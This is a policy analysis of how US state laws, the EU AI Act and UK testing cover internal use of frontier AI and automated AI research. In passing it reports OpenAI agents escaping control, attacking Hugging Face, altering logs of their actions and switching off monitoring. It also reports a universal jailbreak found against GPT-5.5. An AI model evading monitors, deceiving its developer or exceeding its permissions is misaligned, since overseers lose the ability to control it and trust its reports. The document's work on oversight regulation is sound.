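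A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing.

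These duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must happen in one of three ways: a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A tenfold acceleration of AI research is not a catastrophic risk under this definition. A careful company would see that such an acceleration makes a loss of control more likely, and Anthropic's risk reports discuss automated research, but a company that doesn't see this risk can leave the subject out.

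The act also doesn't define "internal use" or list what a summary must contain, so summaries could range from one page to a hundred. It lets the state forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but gives no such permission for internal-use summaries. Instead, it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. That protects trade secrets, but it is a poor way to handle early warnings that the federal government might need.

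Because SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers count as large, a startup could get quite far into an intelligence explosion without breaking any of the act's rules. Suppose it raises $5 billion, trains a model above the computing threshold, sells nothing, and uses the model only for its own research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to give the state a framework or summaries. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report either, because it never makes the model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

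The computing threshold may also become outdated. If training efficiency tripled every year, a company could match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model in three years with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the threshold. It could then do much of its automated research with models that the act does not cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department could propose a test based on research ability, as Chan and colleagues would use to choose the companies.

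Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A researcher who trains models and notices that agents now do most of the team's work usually wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but automating research without disclosing it isn't a violation.

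### Enforcement and the suit against OpenAI

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a lab that needs to raise $20 billion a year, $1 million is 0.005% of that sum, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the penalty.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported the first public accusation under the act, a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could not sue OpenAI for the penalty.

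On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

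SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalises companies that don't follow their published frameworks. Bonta probably chose the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty, whereas in this suit he can ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits.

The fines he seeks could be smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled.

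OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. This is the best evidence so far that the incident rules miss what Chan and colleagues want governments to know. California's reporting duty had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, but a state official said even the attack fell below its threshold.

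That reading can be disputed. The act's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's tests were designed to measure hacking. When the agents tried to alter the records of their actions, they were arguably deceiving OpenAI in a way the tests weren't designed to produce. But the act also requires that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company can easily decide that it didn't.

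Boone notes a more recent case, in which OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is much closer than the earlier case to what SB 53 describes. Whether OpenAI had to tell the state would depend on whether any agent had done this deceptively and on how dangerous OpenAI judged it to be.

A lawsuit is a slow way to learn about incidents. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued about four months after the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI still hasn't given details of every incident it knows about and has mostly handed over public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The court may eventually force OpenAI to hand over its records, but the state would learn nothing from them about Anthropic, Google or Meta.

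### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite the December version, which the amendment had replaced six months before their paper came out. Their criticism still applies because the amended act borrows most of its duties from California's law, and neither law includes the indicators they want.

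The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) contains the amended wording. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. New York would therefore probably have treated the Hugging Face attack as California did. The differences are mostly in how the state runs the system:

- Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The clock can start when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for an internal investigation to finish.
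- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. Large developers pay for it in proportional shares.
- The office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, and it may pass the summaries to other government bodies.
- Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contact people before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years.
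- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The office's power to write rules may be the most useful part of the law for the proposals in the September 2026 paper. It can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. New York could therefore ask for the share of research done by AI without passing another statute. A company might argue in court that this figure has too little to do with catastrophic risk, but the office could reasonably answer that automation affects how well people can control the models. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write rules recognising equivalent federal incident-reporting standards, but the office has no comparable power to add requirements, so new indicators would need a vote in the legislature.

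New York's law also has a gap that matters for internal research, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, the law would not apply, though it presumably would if even one researcher used the model from a Manhattan office.

The amended law has no whistleblower protections of its own either. The New York State Senate's earlier version of the bill, S. 6953-A, did protect employees, and it would have been stricter in other ways. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of a safety incident also included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either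 gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The Hugging Face attack could well have met that definition.

### What happened to the audits

The same early version would have required an annual independent audit. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, assessed the company's internal controls, and signed a report that the company would have had to publish with redactions. The final law omits this requirement, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists among the provisions New York dropped.

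A large developer must still explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and state in its transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could say so. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the law for leaving such involvement almost entirely to the developer.

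State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed to restore a check in May 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a large developer to hire a verifier every year to determine whether it had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and the state could inspect the full report. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do this work.

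Several of the bill's details address problems with the voluntary programmes. The verifier and the developer could not hold a financial stake in each other, and the verifier's pay could not depend on its findings. The state could set the minimum access a verifier gets and impose a waiting period before the verifier's employees could join a frontier developer. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. An audit against a vague framework is easy to pass, but a separate bill from the same senator, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

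Illinois has gone further on audits than California or New York. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire a third party each year for an independent audit of compliance, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law firm finds the Illinois act otherwise very similar to those states' laws, with published frameworks, transparency reports, and reports to the state on catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

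An annual compliance audit would help, but it would be narrower and less frequent than the checks of an embedded auditor. A compliance auditor compares what the company did with what it was required to do, so if neither the law nor the framework requires the company to measure its automation share, the auditor has no figure to check. On the September 2026 paper's central estimates, the tenfold speed-up after full automation would take about a year and a half, so an auditor who came once a year might visit only once or twice during it.

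### The paper's requests against the three state laws

| What the paper wants | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split of research spending | Absent | Absent; the office could add it by rule (§ 1429) | Absent |
| Share of research done by AI | Absent | Absent; could be added by rule (§ 1429) | Absent |
| Pace of progress | Absent | Absent; could be added by rule (§ 1429) | Absent |
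| Use in high-stakes decisions | Partly required: how the company reviews risk before extensive internal use (§ 22757.12(a)(4)) | Partly required: the same (§ 1421(1)(d)) | Partly required: published framework |
| Oversight of internal systems | Partly required: framework and summaries of internal risk (§ 22757.12(a)(10) and (d)) | Partly required: the same (§§ 1421(1)(j) and 1422(2)) | Partly required: framework and risk assessments |
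| Incidents | Partly required: four serious kinds, within 15 days (§ 22757.13(c)) | Partly required: the same kinds, within 72 hours (§ 1422(3)) | Partly required: critical safety incidents |
| Embedded auditors | Absent; companies describe any use of third parties (§ 22757.12(a)(5)) | Absent; the same (§ 1421(1)(e)) | Partly required: annual independent audit from 2028 |

The entries for high-stakes decisions give the laws more credit than a strict reading would. A company must describe how it decides to use a model widely, which is one of the procedures covered by the paper's proposal, but none of these provisions requires it to say what part AI systems play in the decision.

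The laws cover the last four rows better than the first three because lawmakers were worried about disasters, not the speed of research. This makes the laws more useful for overseeing AI systems than for detecting an intelligence explosion. But California already has a confidential channel, a quarterly schedule, penalties for false statements, and an office that receives the documents. Adding a page of standard figures to the summaries would be much easier than creating a new reporting system.

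### A company whose AI does a quarter of its research

Suppose a company in San Francisco earned $3 billion last year. Its best model took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and only its own staff use it. Last quarter, AI completed 25% of the company's research with only high-level human supervision, up from 15% the quarter before. Agents exceeded their permissions nine times, but they hurt nobody and didn't deceive the company.

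Under SB 53 today, the company publishes a framework on its website that describes how it assesses internal risks. It also sends the state a quarterly summary, which could be as short as a statement that the company assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use and judged it to be low. The company doesn't have to disclose the 25% anywhere. The nine incidents don't meet the reporting threshold, and the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until the model is released.

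The state might learn more if the company's own framework set a threshold. If the company had promised extra safeguards once AI did a quarter of its research, it would have to provide them, and its risk assessment would presumably mention that it had reached the threshold. But the company can change the threshold, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

Chan and colleagues haven't drafted a form, but a report covering their indicators might contain the following invented entries:

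| Subject | Entry for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Research spending | 25% on staff, 55% on computing for experiments, 20% on running AI researchers |
| Automation | AI completed 25% of research, weighted by task length; 15% in the previous quarter |
| Pace | Software efficiency doubles every 5 months; previously every 7 |
| High-stakes decisions | An AI system recommended the plan for two of three large training runs, and managers adopted both |
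| Wider internal use | Agents may now start experiments on up to 1,000 chips without approval; previously 100 |
| Oversight | Monitors covered 96% of agent activity; none of the gaps were in training runs |
| Incidents | Nine cases of agents exceeding their permissions; monitors caught seven |

An official reading this report could see that software efficiency was growing about 5.3-fold a year, up from 3.3-fold, while AI took over more of the work. The official could also see that the company had increased tenfold the number of chips its agents could use without permission, in a quarter when they had exceeded their permissions nine times. None of this would prove that an intelligence explosion had begun. The faster growth might have come from a new method or more experiments, and one quarter is a short period. But the official would know to ask the company about growth in its computing power,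 and an auditor could check how the company had arrived at 25%.

The report would be a small burden on the company, because a well-run lab would want most of these numbers for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already calculate several of them. The more serious drawback is the risk of a leak, since a rival would learn a lot from the spending split and the pace of progress. California's restrictions on who may read the internal-use summaries would suit such a report, although the state would need a way to share it with federal officials.

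### Federal testing, bills and pre-emption

No federal agency receives reports like these. CAISI, the government's main body for testing AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. CAISI, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, gets access to models through agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after public release.

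These agreements usefully let government staff test for dangerous abilities with the company's help. But they are voluntary, as are the pledges in the White House Accord. CAISI has no general legal power to demand a company's research records or hold back a release, and testing a model reveals little about how much of the company's work the model does. The government collected data under the Defense Production Act in 2024, which suggests that a president could demand more without waiting for Congress. But the government never adopted the permanent rule, which suggests that this route is fragile.

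Members of Congress have proposed firmer duties. The FRONTIER Act would create national rules similar to New York's. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

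That fine would be a strong threat to a company about to launch a product, but a weaker one to a company that keeps its best model for research. It also differs from the option to pause a single research workload, which Chan and colleagues discuss. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

Federal law could also override the state rules, a step known as pre-emption. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing a proposal to do this through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then published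 a policy framework calling on Congress to override state laws on AI development, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that displaces these acts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, last verified on 24 October 2026, still showed New York's transparency duties starting on 1 January.

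The companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Three states now ask for overlapping reports with different deadlines, and an intelligence explosion would be a national problem. A federal agency could also combine the reports with classified intelligence, which an emergency office in California cannot. But pre-empting the state laws would help only if Congress also created a federal reporting duty. Otherwise, companies would no longer have to send any government in the United States even a summary of the risks from their internal models.

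SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence contract that required secrecy about a particular model could therefore keep that model out of California's summaries, even if it was the company's best model for AI research.

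## How European and British rules compare

The European Union's AI Act lets a public regulator demand documents from an AI company, test its models and order the company to withdraw them. These powers go well beyond those in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. The United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing body but no comparable law to support it. Chan and colleagues criticize current law, including the EU's rules. The text of the Act clearly lacks the indicators they want, but it is much harder to determine whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own research.

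### Which models count, and from when

The Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It has no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as the size of its training dataset. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a company disputing the decision has to supply the evidence.

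The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise it or consider one based on capabilities. A capability threshold would be closer to the September 2026 paper's test of research ability.

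The Act as adopted in 2024 sets out the duties, powers and dates as follows:

| Articles | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 52 | Which models have systemic risk; companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will | 2 August 2025 |
| 53 and 55 | Documentation for all general-purpose models; for systemic risk, also model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
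| 91 to 93 | The Commission may demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a company to fix, restrict or recall it | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the EU rules. The year between the duties taking effect and the Commission's enforcement powers starting was a grace period in which companies could work with the Commission's AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

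The EU's fines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. A company with $3 billion in revenue could owe up to $90 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. A startup with no revenue could owe up to €15 million.

It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers well. In July 2025 the experts who had chaired the drafting called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the office. An office without such staff could receive a report showing research speeding up and not realise that this was unusual.

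### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the systemic-risk duties, and CSET called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, the trade publication PPC Land reported. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

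The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. Several of the required contents bear directly on automated research:

- how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems
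- how its more advanced future models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave
- any developments that materially change the risks, such as newly found scaling laws or designs that need much less computing power
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind

The office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must also update the report when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a material change in the model's permissions or uses.

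These are good questions, but a company can answer most of them without giving any numbers. For example, "Our engineers use the model for coding and data analysis" would arguably be an adequate description of how a model contributes to the development of other models, and it would be true whether AI did 5% of the company's research or 60%.

The chapter names the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. It also requires every signatory to assess four specific risks. One is loss of control, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the definition mentions AI that improves itself or autonomously creates other AI models. A signatory therefore can't ignore automated research as easily as a company can under California's law. But a tenfold acceleration of research under firm human control would not be one of the four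 risks.

For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If one company's next tier were a model that could do half of the company's research unaided, for instance, the AI Office would get a forecast of when that would happen. Such a forecast could give governments more time to prepare than any figure about the past quarter. The weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers, so another company could base its tiers for the same risk on its model's ability to copy itself, and its forecast would not cover research.

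### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test a model before it goes on the market. The evaluators get the access they need, which can include the model's private reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The chapter suggests 20 working days is enough for most tests. The stays planned for Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI are both longer.

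Companies can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if they fail to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. Because so few evaluators are available, a company could often use the second exception in good faith, though it would have to treat the risks as more uncertain.

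After releasing a model, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it. The company normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 working days. METR had no such protection when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

The deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm, and they start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
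|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must file a report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and describe any related pattern of near misses. California's four-item form does not require any of this.

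The attack on Hugging Face shows the difference. The chapter explicitly lists cyberattacks and, unlike California's law, has no exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public statement and too late to serve as a warning. The final report would have had to cover the root cause and probably also the message board that staff had seen in May, as part of a pattern of near misses. OpenAI would have owed these reports only if the rules covered the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

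### Does the Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

If a company eventually releases a model in the EU, the duties also cover the model's earlier internal use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. Duties apply from that point, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The Code also requires signatories to assess risks throughout development.

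The Model Report is not due until the model's release, though. If a company began a large training run in January, used the model internally from March and released it in September, the Commission would learn in January that the model was coming, but the report on how the company had used it would not be due until September. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average. The September 2026 paper's central estimates imply that software efficiency would double in the first four and a half months after full automation, so an intelligence explosion could start during a six-month gap, before the report was due.

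It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that the company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the most thorough analysis and concludes that this "remains an open question". Under Article 2, the Act covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A model used only by its maker doesn't seem to meet that condition.

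Pistillo's most persuasive argument for coverage gets around this in four steps:

1. A company connects its model to tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster. The Act defines the combination as an AI system.
2. Staff in an EU office begin to use it. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with a company that builds its own model into its own system. Once the company puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
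4. The duties for general-purpose models then apply, including those for systemic risk.

This fits how labs work, because a model without tools can't do much research. It also avoids the odd result of the Act covering a company's weaker internal tools but not its most powerful ones, which would happen if the Act applied to internal systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them.

A company could reply that its internal research model is not a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, because Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition. But that phrase may refer only to unfinished models that researchers are still working on, and not to a finished model that does research on other models.

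The third step also depends on a recital, and under EU case law a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo applies this rule to a different argument, but it also weakens his own. If a court read Article 3(63) to exclude internal research models, recital 97 could not bring them back in. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the recital's rule a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and regrets that the Commission's guidelines quote it without explaining its limits.

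Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The guidelines, however, list some internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market. They are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

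Automated AI research falls outside the Act's exception if it is essential to a lab's products. When AI writes over 80% of a company's approved code, as at Anthropic, it is hard to argue that the products don't depend on it. A company could answer that its chatbot runs without the research model and that people could write the code more slowly. That argument weakens as automation rises, so the Act would apply most clearly to the companies closest to an intelligence explosion. A startup that sells nothing would have a stronger claim to the exception, because it has no product that depends on the research.

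The recital's next sentence may close even that gap. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. The natural reading of "always" is that the exception for internal processes does not cover the most powerful models. A company could respond that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply to models on the market, but then the sentence would add almost nothing.

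### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab might claim that an automated AI researcher fits this description. But recital 25 keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act, and it treats research aimed at products separately from scientific research.

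To distinguish scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. Under that law, scientific research happens in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a chemical a year, while improving a production process counts as product research. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would be scientific research, and so would studying a model's inner workings. Making better use of chips or improving a training process would be product research.

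Scale is a doubtful test of whether work is scientific research, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, which would help the labs. But the exemption requires research to be the system's sole purpose. A system that a company uses to build a better commercial model has at least one other purpose, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the kind of research that worries Chan and colleagues.

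Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company releases it or puts it into service. The exemption covers training a model, but not later using that model to train a successor.

### What the text supports

| How the company uses the model | Do the duties for systemic risk apply? |
|---|---|
| Internally at first, then on sale in the EU | Yes, from the start of pre-training, though the Model Report is due only at release |
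| Only internally, by staff in the EU among others, to build commercial products | Probably, but a company would have a serious case against it |
| Only for small, controlled studies of how models behave | Probably not |
| Only internally, by staff outside the EU | Probably not |

The biggest gap is geographic. The argument that the Act covers a company's best research model depends on the model being used in the EU, and the company could keep it away from its offices in Paris and Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, such as research results sent to European colleagues. But that provision doesn't mention models, and most of the Act's duties for systems concern specific high-risk uses, such as hiring, rather than AI research.

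Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release. The laws could therefore cover internal use, but a possible reading gives a regulator much weaker grounds to act than an express duty would. California's act is weaker than the EU's in most ways, but it names internal use explicitly, so showing that it applies doesn't require a four-step argument.

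### British testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models with the agreement of their developers. The EU drafting chairs cited it as a model for recruitment. It pays technical staff far more than government usually does, hires quickly, and has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs also noted that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

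OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows the limits of that arrangement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found that the model was the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

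AISI also tested those safeguards, and within six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's refusals on all types of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. OpenAI released the model even though AISI had been unable to test the final version properly and so could not verify the claim.

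The fix may well have worked, and OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. Without AISI's work, OpenAI might have released the model with the jailbreak still working. But a tester that finds a serious fault needs to be able to check the fix, and AISI had no power to require a retest or delay the release. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission could itself evaluate the model and order the company to restrict it if the safeguards failed.

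The British arrangement is also less like the September 2026 paper's proposals than its reputation suggests. AISI tested how outsiders might misuse GPT-5.5 shortly before its release. Those tests would not show how much of OpenAI's research the model was doing, or who was supervising it.

### Against the paper's requests

The EU's rules are weakest on the indicators of whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The Code doesn't require companies to report how they divide their research spending or how far computing power, data and slow tasks hold them back. The Model Report covers automation but doesn't require a figure for its extent. It also covers new scaling laws and more efficient designs, which would help an expert understand why progress had sped up, but it doesn't require a regular measure that would show the speed-up.

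The rules cover oversight much better. A company has to describe its safeguards and their limits, explain how it decided to go ahead with a model, and update its report if a material change in the model's permissions or uses undermines its safety case. These requirements come close to the paper's request for information on how companies widen internal use. But they don't cover AI's part in high-stakes decisions, so a company could explain how its managers approved a training run without mentioning that an AI system had recommended it.

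The EU already goes further on incidents than the paper, which proposes only "reports of incidents involving internal AI systems". The Code also sets deadlines and covers root causes and near misses. The forecasts of future risk tiers and the six-month development plans also go beyond what Chan and colleagues request, and they are useful because warning time matters so much. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, a commitment that goes beyond making their work visible to outsiders.

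The EU has no embedded auditors. Its outside evaluators test a particular model before release, whereas the paper suggests evaluation before internal use or continuing scrutiny of a company's research. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would have the legal backing that METR and Apollo lack, but they would examine a model rather than a research programme and would leave when the evaluation ended.

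The missing figures would be easier to obtain. Under Article 91, the Commission can request information it needs to assess a company's compliance. The share of a company's research that is automated is relevant to whether it has assessed loss of control properly, so the Commission could reasonably ask for that figure now from any company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The drafting chairs also recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, so the first review would be due around July 2027. Adding a standard set of figures to the Model Report at that point would not require a new law.
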